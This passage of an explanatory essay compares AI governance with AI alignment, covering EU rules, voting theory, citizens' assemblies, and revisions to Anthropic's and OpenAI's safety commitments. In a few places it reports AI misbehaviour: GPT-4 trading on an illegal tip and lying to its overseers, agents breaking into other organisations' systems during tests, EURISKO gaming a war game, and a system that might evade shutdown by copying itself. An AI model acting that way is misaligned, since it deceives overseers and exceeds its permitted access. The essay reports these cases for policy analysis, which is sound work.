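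An article on Mondaq reports that Europe's data protection authorities raised the wider exception as a key concern. Lawmakers partly addressed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had proposed allowing use of the data where "necessary", and Parliament and the Council raised this to "strictly necessary". The digital rights group EDRi still concludes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards.

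Europe's lawmakers put privacy first and treat bias testing as an exception that a firm has to justify. To their credit, they ranked the two values themselves, in text that anyone can read. One drawback of this ranking is that a tool can become biased again after an update, when the firm has already deleted the data it would need to notice. Another is that the rule against sharing the data with other parties could make it harder to bring in an outside auditor, unless the auditor works inside the firm's own systems.

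The larger weakness is that only suppliers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias. Article 4a permits others to look but expressly does not oblige them to. An employer that would rather not know whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic group can choose not to examine the data and say that it is protecting applicants' privacy.

### Open release against control of misuse

When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download it, run it and change it. Researchers can examine it, small firms can build on it cheaply, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company. But users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

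How often that leads to harm is a factual question. Guha and colleagues doubt that restricting open models would do much about bioweapons. They add that restrictions could even reduce safety, because wide use and testing of the models had drawn attention to poor laboratory safety protocols and other weaknesses that governments could fix.

People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether to allow a model's open release. Suppose release would bring benefits worth $100 million, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, so release comes out ahead on average. Someone who thinks a government should not gamble with disasters could accept this arithmetic and still oppose release. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $500 million, and someone who judges by the average would oppose release too. Research into the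 probability is therefore worth paying for, but it may not end the argument. When the estimate is very uncertain, there is a good case for delaying open release, since a developer can open a closed model later but can't withdraw an open one.

The Omnibus offers an example of compromise. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026 according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general image generator falls under the ban if it foreseeably produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. An open developer can therefore comply by building in safeguards that are hard to remove. The developer must also correct misuse that comes to light, but the European Parliament and Council explain that what counts as reasonable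 depends on how it released the system, including open-source release. A company that runs a model on its own website can block an abusive user, while an open developer can do little more than publish a safer version. The law therefore allows open release even though some people skilled enough to modify a model will abuse it.

### What Arrow's theorem proves

A legislature might hope to avoid such choices by finding out what the public as a whole prefers. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there may be no consistent answer to find. Suppose three legislators rank three possible meanings of "fair" for a hiring law:

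| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Equal precision | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates |
| Legislator 2 | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates | Equal precision |
| Legislator 3 | Equal selection rates | Equal precision | Equal error rates |

Two of the three prefer equal precision to equal error rates, two prefer equal error rates to equal selection rates, and two prefer equal selection rates to equal precision. These majority preferences form a cycle, so any of the three definitions can become law, depending on the order of the votes. If the chair first puts precision against error rates, precision wins and then loses to selection rates. If the chair starts with error rates against selection rates, error rates win and then lose to precision.

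Arrow showed that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a method turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. We would want the group to prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and its ranking of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only method that meets all these conditions is dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

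Points systems, for example, avoid circles but fail the last condition. Suppose a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. If three voters rank precision first, error rates second and selection rates third, and two voters rank error rates first, selection rates second and precision third, then error rates win by 7 points to 6. If selection rates, which nobody ranked first, were not on the ballot, precision would win by three votes to two.

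These results don't make democratic law-making arbitrary. Majority votes go in circles only with some sets of rankings. If the options lie on a single scale, such as how strict AI tests should be, and each legislator prefers options closer to their own ideal, majority voting produces a clear winner, which is the middle legislator's choice. Arrow's theorem also covers only rankings. Legislators can argue, trade votes and tell each other how strongly they feel, and the theorem does not imply that they will fail to agree. It does rule out a neutral procedure that identifies the public's will in every case. Whoever decides which options go on the ballot, and in which order, has power over the result, so a law-making body should make those decisions in public.

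### Asking the public

Some organisations have asked the public directly through citizens' assemblies. These bring together people chosen at random to reflect the wider population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one in French-speaking Switzerland that called for privacy protection, transparency and meaningful human control. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports on another in Snohomish County, Washington, where residents spent about 40 hours over three weekends in spring 2026 considering how the county should use AI.

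The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs what it calls alignment assemblies, some with AI developers. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans went online to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, and later used a principle about disability rights from this work in the written rules for its Claude 3 models. The Project took no money from the developers and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*.

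Governments more often hold consultations, which anyone can answer. The European Commission received 1,215 responses to its 2020 consultation on AI, including 406 from individuals and 352 from businesses and their associations, according to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

| Process | People | How they were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly | 40 | At random | 20 proposals, with no binding force |
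| Snohomish County assembly | 29 | At random, balanced by age, gender, background and home area | Recommendations to the county |
| Anthropic's public rules | About 1,000 | Sample of American adults | An experimental model, and one principle in a released one |
| Consultation on the AI Act | 1,215 responses | They chose themselves | Evidence for the Commission's proposal |

The Collective Intelligence Project's work with Anthropic and OpenAI shows that ordinary people can produce usable recommendations on AI in a few days, but it has had little known effect on what companies and governments then did. *Alignment Assemblies*, the organisers' own account, goes rather far in saying that the work "showed that democracy can do a good job deciding how to govern AI".

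### Richer than preferences

Votes and surveys record what people choose but not why. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that this omission is a large part of the problem. Their "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies up to markets and governments, all of which should serve what people value. At present, each layer passes on a cruder version of those values than the layer below. For example, a person's wish for meaningful connection with friends is reduced to daily active users at the platform and to quarterly revenue in the market.

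The paper criticizes both of the usual ways to represent values, as preferences and as written principles. Preferences mix up values with habit, addiction and social pressure, so an hour of compulsive scrolling looks the same as an hour well spent. They also can't record the reasons people exchange when they try to resolve a disagreement. Written principles can include reasons, but are often too loose. A chatbot told to "be helpful" to a student with a take-home exam might supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas, and could defend any of the three. The paper exempts law from this criticism because courts have precedents and methods of interpretation that a company's list of principles lacks.

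Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would limit what counts as a value but let people hold different ones. Their main example is an experiment in which Klingefjord and others asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. An AI interviewer asked participants what they would pay attention to in choosing a good answer. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up caring whether she could talk to trusted, more experienced mentors. Participants then judged, for pairs of values, whether someone who moved from one to the other would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" and looked for the values that came out wisest. Some 89% of participants thought the process and result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

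That is an impressive figure on such a divisive subject, and it suggests that some conflicts soften when people explain themselves. But the participants were agreeing on how a chatbot should talk to someone who remains free to decide for herself, whereas a law on abortion would restrict her choice. Judgements about which value is wiser can also form a cycle, as the three legislators' votes did, and somebody has to choose the algorithm that picks the winners. The false-positive formula also still holds, however richly people describe fairness.

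The paper's proposals for government are more ambitious, with AI representatives that use a structured model of their constituents' values to negotiate with a company's AI in real time, for instance over a project that would displace thousands of people. Edelman and colleagues call their approach "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. It is too early for a legislature to rely on it, but the interviewing method could already improve public consultations.

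### Who takes part, who asks and who decides

Critics of participation doubt that a few dozen people can represent a population. If organisers drew 29 people purely at random, there would be a 23% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Balancing the draw by age or home area helps with the characteristics organisers think of, but does little about people who never answer the invitation. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center started from 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people completed its survey. If they all came from that list, only about one person in ten replied, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't.

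The best reply is that an assembly can find out what people think once they have heard the evidence, which no poll of busy people can do, and a rough cross-section may be enough for that. The alternatives are also less representative. Anyone could answer the consultation on the AI Act, but businesses are much more likely than hospital cleaners to know about it.

Framing is harder to deal with. An assembly that is asked how a county should use AI will find it awkward to answer that it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* lists how to phrase the question, whom to ask and which decision the answer should affect among the design problems that the Collective Intelligence Project's founders had identified. Organisers can let participants rewrite the question and call their own experts. They can also put two versions to separate groups and see whether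 the answers differ, which is cheap to do online.

Another complaint about public input is that nobody has to act on it. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the EU Council, which the Innovation in Politics Institute describes as the EU's first. The panel first met in February 2024, about two months after negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act, too late to change the EU's main AI law. Divya Siddarth, a founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, argued for starting with companies because they were making the consequential decisions. That is a fair reason, but a company can stop consulting the public whenever it likes.

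The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the UK, which would already be in place when the next bill is drafted. Making its decisions binding would go too far, because voters can't remove people who were picked by lot. Requiring legislators to reply to those decisions would be enough. A legislature drafting a hiring law could ask an assembly to choose a row of the fairness table before the first vote, and promise to explain publicly if it chose a different row. Legislators would still make the decision, and voters could still remove them for it.

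## How can rules and company commitments be revised without losing their force?

A legislature that publicly chooses a row from the fairness table may choose the wrong one, or choose well and find five years later that hiring software works differently. If nobody can change the rule, its mistakes stay in force, but if it is easy to change, firms will press for a change as soon as it costs them money. Outsiders often can't tell a good revision from a bad one, because firms will say that circumstances have changed whether they have learned something or want to escape a cost.

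### Why a sincere promise may not last

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes the underlying problem, which economists call time inconsistency. In one example, a government does not want anyone to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. People build houses anyway because they expect the government to give in once the houses exist, and it does. The government's aims never changed, but its best policy switched from refusing defences to building them once the houses were there.

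Suppose an AI developer promises to stop training for six months if one of its models reaches a stated level of danger, and is sure to build such a model eventually. The promise is worth $50 million today, because it attracts staff and reassures customers. The pause will cost $30 million if the main rival pauses too, and $200 million if the rival carries on. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the rival will pause, so it expects the promise to cost

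0.9 × $30 million + 0.1 × $200 million = $47 million

which is slightly less than the promise is worth.

Then the model arrives, and the rival has not paused. The developer has already received its $50 million. Keeping the promise would cost $200 million and breaking it would cost, say, $80 million in lost trust, so the developer breaks it. If the rival had paused, keeping the promise would have cost only $30 million, and the developer would have kept it. The developer keeps the promise only when that costs less than breaking it, and staff and customers who foresaw this would have valued the promise at less than $50 million.

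A fine of more than $120 million would change the decision. It would also force the developer to pause even when pausing made everyone less safe, perhaps because the careless rival took the lead. The developer could instead promise to pause only if its rivals do. That promise is more honest, but if every developer makes it, each can wait for the others and nobody pauses.

### Who may change a rule, and which way

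Lawmakers have several ways to plan for revision, and they differ in who can start a change and whether it tends to make the rule looser or stricter:

| Design | Who triggers a change | On what evidence | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Nobody, since the law expires unless the legislature renews it | None needed | Looser |
| Scheduled review | An official on a set date, though the legislature must then act | Whatever the reviewer collects | Either |
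| Power to amend a threshold | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Technical change, such as better algorithms | Either |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator, after a firm applies | A supervised trial | Looser |
| Incident reporting | The firm that reports, though a regulator or legislature must then act | Harm or a near miss | Stricter |
| Capability commitment | Usually the developer | Its own tests | Stricter |

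A sunset clause gives power to whoever can block a vote. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, and its opponents did not have to show that it had failed. An AI law with a sunset clause would give the industry the same advantage. A legislature could reverse this by putting the expiry date on an exemption, so that firms have to make the case for keeping it.

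Scheduled reviews require someone to reexamine a rule, but they don't require anyone to act on the findings. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, but the legislature can ignore the advice.

The European Commission can act on its own findings by changing some parts of the AI Act without a new law. It can change the compute threshold for general-purpose models, although the European Parliament or the Council can block the change within a few months. It can also add uses to the list of high-risk systems if they are at least as risky as those already there. Removing a use is harder, because the Commission must show that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission could not postpone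 the high-risk duties this way. That required a new law, the Omnibus, which took about eight months to pass.

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with some relief from the usual penalties. Under the AI Act, a firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but must still compensate anyone it harms. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt argues that governments should keep testing new regulatory strategies and use several that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Sandboxes do only part of this, because firms don't apply to try out stricter rules. To learn whether a stricter rule works, a regulator would need a randomised experiment like Gujarat's.

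Incident reports are the most persuasive evidence, but they come only after something has gone wrong. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly an incident can change opinions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further the next month, after lobbying against it the year before. The article also quotes an expert who suspected that tougher rules would help OpenAI keep its lead. Without waiting for new rules, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that the company may have broken existing consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

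### Registers first, rules later

All these designs start from an existing rule. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments know too little about advanced AI to write many detailed rules yet, and should first build the institutions that could write them later.

In 2023, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Before offering such a model in a country, a developer would tell the government how much computation and data went into training it, where the data came from, how the model had been tested and what risks the developer knew of. The information would stay confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test. The original threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield chose it because the government lacked knowledge about models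 beyond that point, and did not claim that danger began there. This partly answers Guha and colleagues' concern that regulators have no accepted way to measure how dangerous a model is when deciding which ones to register.

Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. Software might make this check every time a customer's program called the model. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend the registration of similar models and quickly stop businesses from using them. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch".

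Hadfield proposes a second register for AI agents that make contracts, hire people or sell goods on their own. Anyone an agent cheats needs to know whom to sue. Companies already have to name someone to accept legal papers in each American state where they do business, and she would have agents registered in a similar way. Legislators could decide later whether the user, the developer or eventually the agent itself should pay. Her third proposal is the regulatory market, which would let technical requirements change without new legislation.

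The registers would give officials evidence for tightening or loosening rules, and a duty to disclose goes out of date more slowly than a particular test. The off-switch is less convincing. As with a private regulator's licence, officials may hesitate to suspend a model once thousands of businesses depend on it. Businesses can foresee this, as the people who built on the flood plain did, and may not arrange a substitute. Requiring hospitals and banks to keep a second supplier would make the threat of suspension more believable.

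Buyers also can't check a model that isn't for sale. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so suspending sales would not have stopped them. Hadfield leaves the hardest decision, what evidence should justify a suspension, to later law.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Developers have been revising their safety frameworks since 2023, which provides some evidence of what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required Anthropic to introduce stronger safeguards if a model reached a stated capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. If the safeguards were not ready, the company had "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

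The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, a footnote in the second version widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent ones.

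Anthropic removed the pledge itself on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The capability levels had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and the research organisation RAND had said that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that passing a danger level would persuade governments to act, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

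The policy adds that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. This is the situation in the earlier example, except that here the developer says it is worried about everyone's safety as well as its own losses. The developer may well be right, but the argument also serves its interests.

Anthropic would have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next danger levels, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought such a pause would achieve little. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. A severe automatic penalty can therefore make the evidence that is supposed to trigger it less reliable, especially when the company that would face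 the penalty also runs the tests.

Karnofsky also credits the old policy with a success. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, and he believes its models would not have become as hard to trick without something like the policy. That goal was difficult but achievable, whereas the goals for later levels were so distant that staff did not know where to start.

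### What replaced it

Anthropic must now publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade its progress in public. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the goals by April 2026. One was to launch ambitious research projects and the other was to write an internal report, so neither shows whether the roadmap can make the company do something it would rather avoid.

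Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. The first three rows below summarize the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In that policy, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The last row covers a case for which the policy makes no specific promise.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
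|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
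| The race is close and one competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. Under the new one, it begins with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Its existing protections stay in place. But Anthropic can rarely get clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and without that evidence the new policy does not require it to delay.

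Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a pledge it would not keep, and they value the risk reports because they also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promises and skip the reports. They also argue that if one company can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) similarly says that breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently, and much better than changing it just before a release. Other critics felt misled because they had understood the pause to be a firm commitment and Anthropic had not corrected them.

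The timing makes it hard to tell how much of the revision came from learning. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had contained the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if that model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that level and kept only a higher one. Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Even so, an outsider would have seen much the same thing if the company had dropped the level just because its models were about to reach it.

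An earlier change shows why a ban on loosening commitments would be a mistake. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. The longer interval may well have been safer, even though the change looks self-serving. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made staff test often when they should have tested thoroughly.

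### Who inside a company can refuse?

A promise is harder to drop if someone without a stake in the profits has to agree. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust for roughly this purpose. The trustees own no shares, and Anthropic's founders designed the Trust to gain the power to elect most of the board. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. But changes to Anthropic's safety policy are proposed by the chief executive and the officer in charge of it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The trustees can object to a weaker policy and eventually replace directors who vote for it, but they can't veto it. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent.

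OpenAI's history suggests that even a veto might not be enough. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode shows that directors need staff and investors to accept their decision, which is unlikely if they have not explained it. It can't show that a board would fail to enforce a particular safety promise, because the dispute was not about one.

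When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI also made commitments on safety and governance to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the reorganisation. These commitments may prove the most important part of the arrangement, because OpenAI cannot withdraw them on its own.

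### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work six months after Karnofsky wrote, in February, that he did not expect any leading developer to pause on its own for long because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that in August it had halted one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

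These pauses show that developers will accept some delay even in a close race, but not that a pledge to pause when a model reached a set danger level would have worked. Both companies paused after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and a pause is easier to defend to staff and investors after visible harm than after a worrying test score. The companies also chose what to stop and when to start again. A developer that has promised nothing can still pause, but its competitors can't count on it to pause.

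### How far SB 53 makes a framework binding

California has given some of these promises legal force. The California Legislature requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. They must review it every year (ZwillGen, 2025) and state in it what would lead them to update it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer does not follow its framework, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

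Whether a company has broken a commitment can depend on the wording, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) explains that the framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk but, the group said, had not put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

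A developer that can wait until it releases a model to explain what its promise means has a good deal of freedom. SB 53 also excuses reasonable, good-faith statements about compliance, which may protect a developer that reads its own text honestly but leniently. A court could still reject that reading, and the prospect of defending it gives developers a reason to write more clearly next time.

SB 53 holds a developer only to the framework currently in force, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge, provided the company published the change and its reasons. Anthropic also meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The attorney general therefore probably cannot use SB 53 to enforce most promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, although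 consumer-protection law might apply if a company misled people about them.

The fine is also small, at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, the developer would keep its promise only if breaking it added more than $120 million in costs. SB 53 works better for promises that cost little to keep, such as running a test or publishing a result, where embarrassment and a modest fine may be enough.

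California could make the larger promises harder to drop while still allowing them to be revised. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic rules should take effect only after a two-year delay, so that nobody could change them to suit the moment. Two years is too long for AI, but the state could require 90 days' notice of any change to a framework and hold models already in training to the old version. If Anthropic's pledge had been in a framework covered by such a rule, it would have remained in force until 25 May. A developer could not drop a promise the week a rival was about to release a model, and delaying a sensible correction would usually do little harm. The attorney general could waive the delay for urgent corrections.

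## Where does the comparison with AI alignment break down?

A 90-day wait would make little sense in AI training. Engineers who find a fault in a reward function can change it the same day, and nobody outside the company has hired lawyers or built a product around the old one. Institutions differ from AI systems in several such ways, and these differences affect what lawmakers and AI researchers can learn from each other.

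### Does an institution have an objective?

Engineers who train a system by reward can point to the formula that scores it, but nobody can point to such a formula for a regulator. A statute is usually a compromise between legislators who wanted different things, and officials may discover its purpose only when they apply it. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) gives the example of preventing financial crises, a goal officials can state only in very abstract terms, such as keeping important banks from failing. Once a crisis begins, ministers, central bankers and judges work out the concrete aims together, and sometimes change the law to fit, as Switzerland did when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023.

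The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a system may learn a goal other than the one its formula rewards, as the warehouse robot did. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a real experiment in which game-playing agents made the same mistake. After researchers moved a coin, the agents still ran to where it had always been.

Looking for loopholes in a particular rule carries over well to law, because a selection ratio or a compute threshold is precise enough to test. Raising a single overall score does not carry over, because a regulator judged only on how many fines it imposed would have a clear objective but would probably do a worse job.

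### One owner or many?

A company can retrain a model if it dislikes how the model behaves, but a government has no right to do the same to citizens who disagree with it. In a democracy, the opposition is supposed to resist aims it thinks are wrong.

If 60 of 100 people rating a chatbot's answers prefer blunt medical advice and 40 prefer gentle advice, a model trained to score well with them may learn to be blunt with everyone. A legislature split the same way could let the minority opt out, and the minority could win the next election. Chai (2026) complains in *Alignment as Institutional Design* that training on human ratings "treats a political problem as a technical one". That seems right for a model with millions of users, and Arrow's theorem rules out a neutral way of combining their rankings.

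On this point, AI developers have more to learn from legislatures than legislatures have to learn from them. Minority rights, publicly stated reasons and a way to reverse decisions would be useful in deciding how a chatbot behaves. Legislators can learn from techniques for combining people's ratings, but those techniques can't replace a legislative vote.

### Can anyone ask the agent what it meant?

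In the early 1980s a program called EURISKO beat human players at a naval war game, partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could keep manoeuvring. The organisers changed the rules after each win, and finally told EURISKO's creator, Douglas Lenat, that he and the program were no longer welcome. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that nobody has to tell a human admiral not to sink his own ships, and that junior officers would stop one who tried.

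A court can also question an official or a company director under oath, compare the answers with emails and punish lies. A language model can answer questions, but its explanation may not describe what produced its decision. In a 2023 experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied to its overseers. People also trade on illegal tips and lie about it, but they have to weigh the risk of prison.

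General duties such as reasonable care therefore suit people better than software, even though language models have become better at filling gaps in their instructions. AI researchers, however, can reset a model and test it in thousands of invented situations. A regulator can't do that to a company, whose staff remember each inspection and prepare for the next. The nearest legal equivalent to looking inside a model is the power to demand documents and interview staff.

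### How fast do errors spread?

If 20 officials in separate offices each have a 5% chance of misreading a new rule, on average one of them will get it wrong, and applicants who compare decisions may notice that one office differs from the rest. If a single AI system with the same 5% chance replaces all 20, the average error rate stays the same, but there is a 5% chance that every decision is wrong in the same way, and applicants have no other office to compare it with.

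Software also reacts faster than people can intervene. Share prices fell by 23% in one day in 1987. Danielsson and Uthemann blame trading programs that sold because prices were falling, which pushed prices down further. Exchanges now halt trading when prices drop too quickly. A regulator could use a similar emergency stop on a product or a licence, but the power to suspend statutes this way would be dangerous.

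Errors spread by copying in law as they do in AI, but more slowly. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so any mistake in them now affects all three states. The practice of releasing a model to a few users first also carries over well to law, since a legislature can try a rule in one city or, as Gujarat did with its auditors, on a random half of the firms.

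### Can anyone undo the damage?

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can restore last week's version. A legislature can repeal a law, but by then some people depend on it and will campaign to keep it. Congress took nineteen years to stop drug companies from getting repeated holds on generic competitors. A sunset clause is a rough legal equivalent of restoring the earlier version, though it also removes laws that work.

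AI researchers worry that an advanced system might hide from people trying to shut it down and copy itself elsewhere, so they have good reason to demand near-certainty before anyone builds one. Lawmakers should not hold an ordinary rule to that standard, because they can usually repeal or amend a bad one. The exception is a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, where the harm would be permanent even if the rule were later changed.

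### Does calling a rule misaligned favour doing nothing?

An engineer who doubts a system can leave it switched off, but when lawmakers hold back a rule they doubt, companies go on selling AI, subject only to older laws such as those on negligence and discrimination. The paperclip story obscures this difference because the chief executive would only have run short of paperclips if he had given no order. Critics can therefore object that the language of misalignment makes every proposed rule look faulty and leaves out the harm of having no rule.

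Supporters of the language reply that a mismatched rule can do harm, and that it also uses up political will, since legislators who have just passed an AI law may think they have dealt with the subject. How strong this reply is depends on how likely a better law is in each case. Take a flawed rule that would bring a net benefit of 20 a year, and a better one that would bring 70 a year but needs three more years of work. Over ten years, the flawed rule is worth 200. If the legislature waits, and has a 60% chance of then passing the better rule, it can expect

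0.6 × 7 × 70 = 294

If it passes the flawed rule now, it can still replace the rule after three years, which would add 50 a year for seven years, or 350. Passing the rule now is better if the chance of replacing it later is above about 27%, because 200 + 0.27 × 350 is roughly 294.

Recent experience suggests that lawmakers keep legislating on AI after passing a first law. New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, the European Union amended the AI Act within two years, and California added laws on auditors a year after SB 53. But some of these changes postponed or narrowed duties, so they are weak evidence that flawed laws get better.

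The calculation also assumes that the flawed rule does some good. A rule has negative value if it leads an employer to hire fewer men without helping any women, and a licence may too if it persuades the public to trust an unsafe product. Waiting is then better even if no better rule follows. A critic who only lists a rule's faults can fairly be accused of favouring inaction, but the charge is less fair against the 2024 article that named the regulatory alignment problem, which also recommended incident reporting and light registration.

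### When the regulator uses AI as well

The difference between people and software narrows as officials start to use software themselves. Normally, a financial supervisor is the principal and a bank is the agent. A bank that delegates decisions to AI becomes a principal too, because it has to control its software. If the supervisor also delegates decisions to AI, it has to monitor both the bank and its own system. Danielsson and Uthemann call this a "two-sided" principal-agent problem. Each side gains a layer of delegation, and each new agent can take actions that the people above it do not see.

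AI will probably do well at routine supervision, such as detecting fraud, where data is plentiful, the rules seldom change and mistakes are small. It is much less likely to handle crises well. Each systemic financial crisis differs from the last, and a typical developed country has one every 43 years on average, so a single country's records offer few examples to train on.

Supervisors and banks may also buy their AI from the same few suppliers. If a bank's system misses 10% of problems and the supervisor's system independently misses 10%, only 1% go undetected by both. If they use the same system, the full 10% could go undetected. AI regulators are especially exposed, because the best tools for examining a developer's models may come from that developer. For example, METR used OpenAI's models in its investigation of OpenAI's agents. The SocioHack model also failed to detect most of its own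 loopholes, so a regulator would be unwise to check a firm's plans with the firm's own model.

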